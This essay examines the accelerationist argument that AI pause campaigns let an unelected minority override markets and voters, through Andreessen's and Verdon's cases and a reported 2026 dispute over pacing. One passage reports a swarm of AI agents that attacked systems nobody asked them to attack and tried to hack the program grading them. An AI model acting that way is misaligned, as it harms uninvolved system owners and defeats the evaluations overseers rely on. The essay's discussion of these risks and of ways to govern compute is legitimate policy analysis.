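# The accelerationist charge that AI pause campaigns override society's choices

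## Who the accelerationists are and what pause campaigners ask for

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, charge that campaigns to pause or stop it would let a small, unelected group of researchers, donors and executives overrule the public and the market. They say this group would use warnings of catastrophe to win legal limits that bind everyone, including people who heard the warnings and did not believe them. They call this illegitimate because buyers, builders and voters never gave the group that authority, and because people who had no part in the decision would miss out on the technology's benefits.

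The charge can be called "minority veto", which is a summary and not a quotation. Much of the dispute is about whether a pause campaign blocks what others have chosen, as a veto does, or tries to talk them out of it. The charge has two main proponents. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, argues that markets should decide how technology develops, rather than unaccountable experts. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, argues that a halt would require control over everyone. Verdon co-founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement, and Andreessen is its best-known supporter.

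### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began online, and its earliest known trace is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous authors, whose handles on Twitter (now X) were @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could cause human extinction, a risk that e/acc supporters mostly consider negligible. They add that even if the risk were real, a free market with many competing AI systems would contain it better than a regulator could. This second argument lets them oppose restraint without first showing that the risk is negligible.

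The other half of the name comes from the British philosopher Nick Land. Land described capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society and can break through its own limits if it intensifies. He did not promise that humans would fare well. Verdon and his co-authors also treated technology and capital as a single process that drives itself, but they described a better outcome, in which AI helps to end poverty and war and spreads conscious life into the universe, using ever more energy. This view is hard to reconcile with the complaint that pause campaigns override society's choices. If the process drives itself, the public is not choosing its course, and a campaign that slowed it would interfere with that process more than with a public decision.

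For a year and a half the movement's most prominent voice was anonymous. On 1 December 2023 *Forbes* identified "Beff Jezos" as Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google, and said that naming him was in the public interest. A voice analysis at the University of Colorado Denver supported the identification. Andreessen had already endorsed the account in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, which closes with a list of "patron saints" of techno-optimism, his name for the view that technology and markets drive nearly all human improvement and that nobody should slow them. The list is alphabetical and begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, with Land further down. Andreessen and Verdon both have a financial stake in AI, since Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in AI companies and Verdon co-founded Extropic, which designs chips for AI.

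Supporters often put "e/acc" in their social media profiles, as Andreessen and the investor Garry Tan did. They call their opponents "doomers" and "decels". "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is an insult for anyone who wants to slow technology. Accelerationists use it online as readily for AI safety researchers as for degrowth environmentalists, who want economies to produce and consume less. The word doesn't distinguish someone who wants outside auditors in a laboratory from someone who wants a worldwide ban, so a good argument against the ban can seem to count against the auditors too.

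Wanting faster AI progress does not always mean opposing restraint. The writer Venkatesh Rao argued for slowing frontier AI on accelerationist grounds in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

### Pause, ban and pacing

A pause would halt the development of AI more capable than today's frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, either for a fixed term or until stated conditions are met. The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The request did not cover existing systems or less powerful ones. The letter called on governments to impose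 a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly, but the labs carried on training. It also objected to leaving decisions of this size to unelected technology leaders, which is much the same complaint that accelerationists make against the letter's signatories.

A ban on superintelligence would forbid only AI that outperforms humans at practically every mental task. It need not have an end date. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for example, would keep the ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and until the public supports building it.

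Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities. This demand comes largely from inside the industry, and its most prominent advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time they need to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Under his plan, each lab would first give a team of evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, a step Anthropic committed to on its own. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though some of that coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as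 anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made no sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in serious ways, so researchers could have learned little from them about how such behaviour arises. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

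Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. Yet the same essay proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build the next generation of AI systems. Pacing and pausing may differ less in practice than his wording suggests, since a company that reaches a legal limit has to stop there for a while.

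These differences decide how much of the accelerationist charge applies. A prohibition binds everyone who might build the forbidden system for as long as it lasts, so it is the hardest to enforce. A company that spends another three months testing its own model overrides no one else's choices. Most of the current debate is about proposals between these two, in which some developers and officials would decide how fast other developers can go.

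### The slowdown dispute of 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, so that the option would exist later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed it. The letter did not ask anyone to pause or slow down at that point, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).

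Amodei went further on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

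Amodei's rivals agreed surprisingly quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI did so the same day and said his company would match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI also agreed, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of America's frontier models, according to the same article. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips that most of this work runs on, disagreed and dismissed the risks as overblown. The endorsements were easier to give than a real slowdown would be to carry out, because they backed a general aim and Amodei's essay had committed Anthropic itself only to admitting the evaluators.

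President Donald Trump rejected the idea within two days. Speaking to reporters at his golf resort in Ireland on 13 September, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He acknowledged that guardrails were possible, but said that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. The next day he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In the same post, which Chitwood (2026) reproduces in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*, he also asserted that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

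That last claim had some basis. In June, Garekar recounts, the White House had banned two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It relied on export control law because the country had no safety law specific to AI. Trump therefore accepts some halts, but he objects to a general slowdown and to letting the companies or their critics decide when one is due.

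On 29 September, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary one-page accord that he called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight and refers only vaguely to future laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. Amodei signed but told reporters that the pact was only "a start". When he announced the accord, Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, although a summit with Xi Jinping had brought some progress, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). At the end of November, Anthropic unilaterally put off pre-training its next model until at least January, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training,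 urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pre-training is the stage in which a model first learns from very large amounts of data.

### From fringe to elite

When e/acc took shape, its supporters could describe their opponents as a fringe of philosophers and nonprofit researchers with a theory about extinction, though this was never quite accurate, since Musk had signed the 2023 letter. The description no longer fits, because the people who now ask for restraint run the companies that build frontier models, and more than a thousand employees of such companies have signed a related request. Accelerationists cannot easily dismiss them as ignorant of the technology or hostile to it. But these people have not joined the pause campaign. Amodei rejects a pause in terms that Andreessen could accept, and counting him as a pause advocate repeats the mistake built into the label "decel".

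The same change also strengthens the other half of the charge. A few chief executives who propose to agree among themselves how fast a technology should advance look far more like an elite than a nonprofit with a petition did, and they are much more able to get their way. Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. He needs one because competition law can prohibit agreements between rivals to limit production, which usually leave customers worse off.

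David Sacks, the investor who shaped much of Trump's AI policy, made this point immediately. He wrote that Amodei's call smacked of "regulatory capture", in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In his view, established labs would lock in their lead while newer rivals carried the burden. Trump instead asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Both men suspect the labs' motives, but their forecasts are opposed, since strict rules are unlikely to both entrench the large labs and ruin them.

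Sacks also conceded that he would support a decision to slow down if the labs' unreleased models were frightening enough, and he told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". By that standard, Anthropic's delay of its own training is an ordinary business decision, and the objection applies only when a lab wants its competitors bound by the same restraint. Amodei answers that one company acting alone cannot remove the danger. He also says that society must have a say in how the technology is used, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation.

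Some people who do not want faster AI development also distrust the labs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for restraint while the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that every part of his plan would benefit the company. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but doubts that the proposed oversight would work. He expects that evaluators working inside a lab for much less pay than its staff would eventually apply for jobs there, and he notes that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it. Sacks would leave the decision to each company, whereas Karpf wants public authorities to make the rules and hold the industry liable for the harm its products cause.

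## Andreessen's case: markets should decide, not unaccountable experts

Sacks's advice that the labs slow down on their own if they want to fits a broader belief that companies and their customers should decide how technology develops. The best-known recent statement of that belief is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Many of its paragraphs are single sentences beginning "We believe", so readers have to piece the argument together.

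### The argument of the manifesto

Andreessen begins with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central office can plan an economy well, because the knowledge it would need is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what her customers ask for and an engineer knows which part keeps failing, but neither could write it all down for a ministry, and much of it would be out of date by the time it arrived. Prices still let people act on one another's knowledge. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. Andreessen concludes that the centre "knows nothing" and that central planning must fail.

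Andreessen also sees markets as resting on consent. A sale needs a willing buyer and seller, and it goes ahead only if both benefit. A firm that misjudges its customers loses them and must improve or close. He calls this market discipline and says that monopolies, cartels and centralised institutions escape it. He seems to have the same escape from discipline in mind when he calls credentialed experts "unelected, and unaccountable". He writes that they are "playing God with everyone else's lives" and bear none of the consequences.

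Andreessen also argues that most of the gains from technology go to the people who use it. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the economic value it produces and the rest of society gets the other 98%. He therefore calls innovation in a market philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". (Strictly, that is the ratio of the total value to the creators' share.) If the estimate is right, anyone who holds back a useful technology takes far more from the public than from the company that makes it.

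Andreessen argues that slowing AI would lose the public lives as well as money. He describes AI as a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

The manifesto then lists its enemies, including "vetocracy", a word the political scientist Francis Fukuyama popularised for a system in which so many groups can block a decision that little gets done. This is the closest the text comes to describing a minority veto, but Andreessen lists it between bureaucracy and gerontocracy and does not apply it to AI. Another enemy is the Precautionary Principle, which in its strict form means holding back a new technology until someone has shown that it is safe. A pause that lasts until developers can prove their systems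 safe would follow this form. Andreessen says that the principle would have prevented nearly all progress since humans first used fire. He also says that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, but most histories trace it to West German environmental law of the 1970s.

a16z has kept this case in circulation. In January 2026 it re-released a conversation about the manifesto between Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), the firm's founders, and a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which Andreessen says that open markets should shape AI's future, and not regulation. Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues (2026), in *Ben Horowitz*, a podcast episode from February, discussed whether anyone can or should pause AI, and Horowitz recalled telling an official in the Biden administration that regulating AI means regulating mathematics. The firm's podcast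 list, which appears beside a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), also includes an episode called *The Case Against an AI Pause*, with Eddy Lazzarin and Theo Jaffee.

### "Deceleration", and no mention of a pause

In the manifesto, Andreessen names "deceleration" as an enemy, along with de-growth and depopulation. He never uses the word "decels", though people often remember the manifesto as an attack on "decels" who want to pause AI. He also mentions no pause campaign, although the Future of Life Institute's open letter had come out seven months earlier.

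Some of the confusion goes back to first reports such as Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), which turned his sentence about deceleration into one about "any pause on AI development". A critic at 404 Media who accused Andreessen of fighting a straw man expected to be called a "decel" for it, so the slang entered the discussion through an opponent. The Axios paraphrase is a fair inference, since a pause is a kind of deceleration and "existential risk" comes first in Andreessen's list of names for what he calls a demoralisation campaign. But the list also includes "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management", so his target was a whole attitude to technology, of which AI safety was one part.

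He also says that his enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas. A few lines later he writes, less generously, that resentment and bitterness have led the people who hold these ideas to mistaken values. Still, he proposes to persuade them by explaining that their fears are unwarranted, and most pause campaigners would say that they, too, are trying to persuade people.

Andreessen's argument for markets makes no appeal to elections, although the word "unelected" suggests that he wants voters to decide. If a legislature passed a pause after an election fought on the issue, the legislators would have a mandate, but his points about scattered knowledge and lost lives would apply just as much, and he would presumably still object. In his version, a pause overrides society's choices only if what people buy and build counts as what society has chosen.

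### Knowledge, and harm to people outside the sale

Hayek's argument is strongest against a government that tries to decide what an economy should produce. Prohibiting something requires much less knowledge. Officials who banned lead from petrol had to know that lead is poisonous, but not how much petrol each town would need. The relevant knowledge about frontier AI is also less scattered than Andreessen implies. A customer can tell whether a chatbot helps with her work, but not whether the next model will deceive its developers. The few people who might find out mostly work in a handful of laboratories. Hayek's argument does count against an official who claims to know the right speed for AI progress, so it is a stronger objection to a government schedule than to a simple ban.

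Hayek himself accepted rules against harmful products. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that a government can forbid certain poisonous substances, or require precautions in their use, without damaging competition, provided the benefits outweigh the social costs. He also recognised that prices fail when a factory's smoke and noise harm people who never agreed to put up with them, and he thought society then needed some other means of control. By this reasoning, an admirer of Hayek could still oppose a pause if its costs, which could be very large, outweighed the danger, but could not reject it simply because a government imposed it.

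Nordhaus's figures can show why smoke is a problem for the argument from consent. Suppose a product creates 100 in value, of which the seller keeps 2 and the buyers get 98, but does 150 of damage to people who neither make it nor buy it. The seller and buyers still gain, so they trade as before, and society as a whole loses 50. They agreed to the sale, but nobody asked the people who bear the damage. The estimate that creators keep 2% doesn't address this, because it covers only how the people who gain divide their gains. Nordhaus has spent much of his career studying one such harm, climate change, and has long argued for a tax on carbon emissions.

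The figure of 150 is hypothetical, and the two sides dispute whether AI does that much damage. A harm of 30 would leave society 70 better off, though the people harmed would still not have consented. Pause campaigners face the same objection, because patients who would have lived longer with faster AI progress have no say in a pause unless they can vote somewhere that decides on it. So neither a sale nor a petition can settle whether the public has consented to AI.

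### The "murder" claim

Andreessen's claim about murder also concerns people who have no part in the decision but would die because a treatment came too late. Delay can cause such deaths. Fortune (2023) doubted that anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and the 2023 letter did exempt existing and less powerful systems. But more capable general models may also be better at medical research, so halting frontier development could still lead to deaths.

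Fortune also asked about the lives that AI might end, which Andreessen leaves out of his count. Both kinds of death matter in medicine too. While a new drug goes through years of testing, some patients die whom it would have saved. Few people call this murder, because the same tests keep out drugs that kill.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the omission. Around 60 million people die each year, and about 8 billion are alive. If AI were about to abolish death, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths. The delay would still save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, since 0.75% of 8 billion is 60 million. If the delay led to one million deaths, a reduction of about one in 8,000 would be enough. This calculation leaves out future generations and assumes that a delay makes people safer. Andreessen would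 deny that assumption. He warns in the manifesto that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. If a pause handed the lead to such a rival, it might increase the danger.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay for a16z's website, Andreessen had given his reason for leaving out deaths from AI. He argued that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what evidence would prove them wrong or how anyone would notice the danger approaching. He thought their answer came down to "You can't prove it won't happen!" The essay also describes AI as a technology that people own and control like any other, and dismisses killer robots as something from the movies (Andreessen, 2023).

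The demand for a test is reasonable, and some warnings about AI in 2023 were too vague to meet it. But Andreessen's own claim has the same weakness, because nobody can observe the deaths that faster AI development would have prevented, so both sides are forecasting. The attack by AI agents that alarmed Amodei in 2026 was far from causing extinction, but it counts against the assurance that people control AI as they control other tools.

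### Baptists and bootleggers

*Why AI Will Save the World* also contains an argument about motives, which Andreessen borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle. Yandle had noticed that two very different groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists thought drinking was wrong and gave the law its respectable reasons, while bootleggers wanted the legal shops closed so that they could sell more.

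In Andreessen's version, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, the Baptists are the people who spread a "moral panic" about AI and the bootleggers are those who take advantage of it. By bootleggers he meant company heads who would profit from rules that shut out start-ups and open-source competitors. He said he would not normally question the Baptists' motives, but he did so here because he found their position so extreme. Four months later, he wrote in the manifesto that its enemies were not bad people.

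In Yandle's account, a law can have sincere supporters and still enrich someone else, so evidence that AI researchers mean what they say does not refute it. By the same reasoning, a law with greedy supporters may still be a good law. The account also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies that regulation could burden.

### Sacks's version

David Sacks, an ally of the accelerationists in this dispute but not a founder of e/acc, applied the argument to the labs in September 2026. He was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and chairs a council that advises the president on science and technology (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks told the labs that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He objected to the list of requests that came with their offer to slow down.

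He wrote that the labs should stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. He also rejected the labs' choice of evaluator, the nonprofit METR, which he called "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him as saying that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory ...". He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

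Product liability is a better answer to outside harm than anything in the manifesto. If the maker in the earlier example had to pay for the 150 of damage, it would lose money on every sale and withdraw the product. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, which has no sympathy for Sacks, agrees that liability is a key issue, because Big Tech's growth has depended on costs that nobody accounted for properly. According to Constantin, the European Union also treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, which means that a maker can owe damages even if it was not careless.

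Liability works less well for rare disasters. Suppose the product has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing 150,000 of damage, which again averages 150. A company worth 1,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is 1. It still earns 2 from the product, so it goes ahead. If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to sue. Liability therefore suits the harms that courts already deal with, but pause campaigners worry mostly about rare disasters.

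Sacks's advice also raises the antitrust problem that led Amodei to ask for a waiver. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). About a week later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, alleging an agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. A complaint does not show that anyone broke the law, but this one suggests that the labs' antitrust concern was not just a pretense. Each lab could still stop alone, as the libertarian magazine Reason pointed out in *AI executives want international regulation. They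 could just slow down themselves* (2026).

Critics who want more regulation have also attacked the waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

### Whether capture fits a pause

Wang (2026), in *In Defense of the Revolving Door*, cites a widely used definition from the scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who define capture as turning regulation "away from the public interest" to serve the regulated firms. By this definition, a rule that an industry requested or would gain from is capture only if it also leaves the public worse off, and whether a pause would do so is in dispute. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the word for a different reason. He prefers "regulatory robbery" because, he argues,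 big business created these rules and so has no need to capture them.

The economist Alex Tabarrok rejects the capture story. Cowen (2026), his co-author on the blog Marginal Revolution, agrees in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* that the standard model of regulatory capture does not apply to the labs' call for a slowdown. Their view is most plausible for a pause of the kind the 2023 letter proposed. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of its rivals and a law stops all work beyond that lab's level for a year. The rivals can use the year to catch up. An approval process would instead protect a large lab's lead, possibly for years, because the lab can easily pay for audits and lawyers that a start-up with ten employees may not be able to afford. The charge of capture is therefore much stronger against licensing than against a halt.

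A halt could still benefit the big labs in one way. Each spends huge sums on training largely because the others do, so if they all stopped at once, they would save that money and keep selling their existing models. Cartels profit from restricting competition in much the same way. But the labs' gain would shrink as weaker competitors caught up and pushed prices down.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the warnings are sincere. Several executives who now warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and he thinks inventing the danger would be a very foolish plot. Experts with no ties to the companies are also worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. This is good evidence against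 the claim that companies invented the danger to win favourable rules, but weaker evidence about who would gain from a particular law, which was Yandle's concern.

Cowen also believes the executives are sincere, but he attributes their behaviour to rivalry. He thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk each distrust the others with very powerful AI, and each wants to win the race because he believes that would be best for everyone. Cowen advises watching the labs' spending on computing power, which was still rising quickly when he wrote in September. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone its next training run was a real sacrifice, but a delay of a month or two fits his theory if the company keeps buying chips.

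## Verdon's case: a halt would need control over everyone

Anthropic could postpone its own training run without permission or enforcement, but a halt that binds every developer would have to be enforced. Guillaume Verdon's main argument is about how far that enforcement would have to reach. He set it out in June 2026 in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a long interview on the Manifold podcast with its host, Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University. They spoke at Manifest, a Berkeley conference that attracts both people who fear AI and people who build it, just after the White House had banned two of Anthropic's models.

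Accelerationists had voiced the underlying suspicion three years earlier. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), diyhpl.us' transcript of an online conversation, a speaker recalls that e/acc's founders bonded over disliking people who would destroy the "techno-capital machine" and "give the keys to a few hall monitors instead".

### From a halt to rule by a few

Verdon began with where he thought a halt would end, and Hsu then worked out the route, which he called a syllogism. Between them they made five claims:

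1. Whoever keeps building AI will outcompete whoever stops. Verdon's slogan for this is "accelerate or die". Hsu illustrated it with a world of two regions, one slowing AI down and the other racing ahead, and said that the second would dominate.
2. A halt must therefore cover the whole world. Hsu supplied this claim. If everyone except Singapore stopped, he said, Singapore would win, so people who want a halt need a world government.
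3. Someone must then control all computing power. Hsu spoke of central control over the whole planet, and Verdon extended it to "every ounce of compute" and anyone trying to build a computer in a basement.
4. Power on that scale attracts people who seek power. This is Verdon's claim, and he said he could "pretty much guarantee" it.
5. The result is rule by a few. In Verdon's account, the rulers would own a single AI that understood people well enough to manufacture their consent to anything, and democracy would be "a pure illusion".

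Hsu made most of the argument linking a halt to a world government, and Verdon agreed with it. Neither accused most people who fear AI of seeking power for themselves. Hsu called most of them altruists, and Verdon said the danger probably lay with "their bosses or their boss's boss".

Hsu also used the word "veto", but he meant that people who fear AI would reject any future in which humans disappear, however impressive the machines that replaced them. Most of the public would presumably reject it too, so it is hard to call this a minority's veto.

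### Variance, information and a right to computing power

Verdon says that people who want a halt are "trying to kill variance", by which he means the range of different things that people try. Each start-up or laboratory is a separate experiment. Most fail, and a few make discoveries that nobody could have predicted. If each experiment has a 1% chance of a breakthrough, 100 independent experiments have about a 63% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>), while five have about a 5% chance. An authority that allowed only five would lose most of the discoveries, unless it could tell in advance which experiments would succeed.

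Hsu objected that people who fear AI would accept plenty of variance if the risk of a disaster for humanity stayed very low. Verdon answered that they "can't make that trade", because disruptive inventions come from the same rare, extreme outcomes. But his reasoning also applies to accidents: if each of the 100 experiments has a 1% chance of an accident that harms everyone, the chance of at least one such accident is also 63%. When a start-up fails, its investors lose their money and the other 99 companies carry on, whereas a disaster that killed everyone would end the other experiments too. Variance is most valuable where failures stay small, and the two sides disagree about whether failures of frontier AI would stay small.

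Verdon also makes an argument about information that resembles Hayek's. He says that little information reaches the top of a large system, so the top should exert only a little control. His example is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies. He told Manifold that he used to want no centralisation and now thinks some balance is necessary. He could accept some regulation of AI, but he thinks every current proposal has the wrong scope and that it is best to have no regulation until people understand how the technology works.

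This concession could justify more control than he intends. A limit on the computing power used for one training run is a single number, like an interest rate, so it fits his principle much better than a licensing office that studies every new model. He could still reply that nobody knows the right number, and that inspectors would need a great deal of information from below to enforce it.

Verdon wants new constitutional rights to keep power spread out. He would extend the US First Amendment's protection of free speech to "synthetic speech", meaning what AI systems produce. He would also add a "Second Amendment" for computing power, modelled on the right to keep and bear arms, an idea he had already discussed in 2024 in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*. He argues that if only governments or a few approved bodies could own AI chips, they would use them to gain more power and to shape what everyone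 else thinks. He wants a smaller gap between citizens and the centre, but does not insist on a supercomputer in every basement.

Such a right could still allow a limit on the largest clusters of chips. Americans have a right to own guns, for example, but federal law has barred civilians from buying newly made machine guns since 1986. The right would also help the market for personal AI hardware, in which Verdon has an interest through his company, Extropic, which had raised about $14 million when Reason interviewed him.

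### Every computer, or only advanced chips?

The claim about basements is the weakest of the five, at least for now. Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. The best of these chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. The campaign group PauseAI points out in *Building the Pause Button* that these machines already have remote kill switches. *AI breakout time* adds that sales worth $400 million are much easier to trace than sales worth $40,000.

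Singapore, Hsu's example, could refuse to join a halt, but it could not keep building AI for long without foreign chips. A halt would need the cooperation of the countries in the chip supply chain, which is far less than a world government. China is the hard case because it makes some of its own AI chips. Verdon expects China and the United States would both sign a deal to pause and secretly break it, because the gains from cheating would be too great.

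David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an indefinite international moratorium and has a plan that he says does not depend on trusting China. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) describes a "hardwired" pause, which he worked out with a team of 26 researchers. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run models that are already trained. The new chips would run only approved models, so nobody could use them to build a better one, even after stealing or smuggling them. Krueger says that governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing AI chips. That would leave fewer than 10,000 missing out of every 10 million, far fewer than a frontier lab uses.

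The plan leaves ordinary computers alone, but someone would have to approve the models and so decide which AI systems people could run on the new chips. Verdon's "Second Amendment" would forbid that kind of authority. A simple limit on the size of training runs would avoid this problem, because nobody would have to judge the models themselves.

Chips that companies have already bought are also harder to track than new ones, according to *The Closing Window*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that current American export rules alone cannot verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect its diversion through a third country, or prevent a barred buyer from renting similar computing power through the cloud. Krueger's 99.9% therefore depends on a tracking system that governments would first have to build.

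The longer a halt lasts, the stronger Verdon's point becomes. In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), which introduces their paper *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Otto and Koopmanschap suggest that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which a training run is too small for governments to police. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years it takes about 100. Inspectors would then have to search office buildings as well as a few dozen large data centres, or the halt would lapse. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a halt, since researchers find many of them through large experiments. Governments could slow them further by restricting the research itself, but then Verdon's warning that they would have to ban "whole branches of knowledge" would begin to come true.

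Verdon's own work might bring that day closer. He speaks of getting 10,000 times more intelligence per watt from Extropic's kind of computing. If that held for training, a job that now needs a 100-megawatt data centre would need 10 kilowatts, about as much as four electric ovens. His picture of universal policing poorly describes a pause of a year or two, but it is more plausible for a ban lasting decades.

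### Concentrated power without a pause

The claim that great power attracts people who abuse it also applies without a pause, and Verdon himself applies it to Anthropic. He says the company is obsessed with creating a "singleton", a single AI far more powerful than any rival, and seems close to succeeding. He considers Amodei a good person who may not realise how dishonest other people can be, and he thinks someone worse could take over the company. He cites the White House ban as a sign that Anthropic had already lost control of its own model. If a system has only one central node, he says, anyone who corrupts that node controls the whole system.

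Verdon blames Anthropic's beliefs for this and says that the market does not want a singleton. But private investors funded Anthropic, customers pay for its models, and it took the lead while nobody was enforcing a pause. Markets can evidently produce the large gap in capabilities that he calls the greatest danger. He wants to spread AI through open-source models and more competing labs, and he wants even Elon Musk, whom he admires, to have rivals. A government that took over the best lab and banned the rest would make the gap permanent, as he fears, but a limit on every lab, including the leader, would not.

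### Why fear a pause that cannot work?

Verdon also holds that nobody has the power to stop progress, but he thinks a regime that tried to stop AI would bring suffering and oppression even if it failed. People cannot change where technology is going, he says, but they can avoid causing needless suffering on the way. Similarly, when the United States prohibited alcohol in the 1920s, Americans went on drinking and the ban enriched organised crime.

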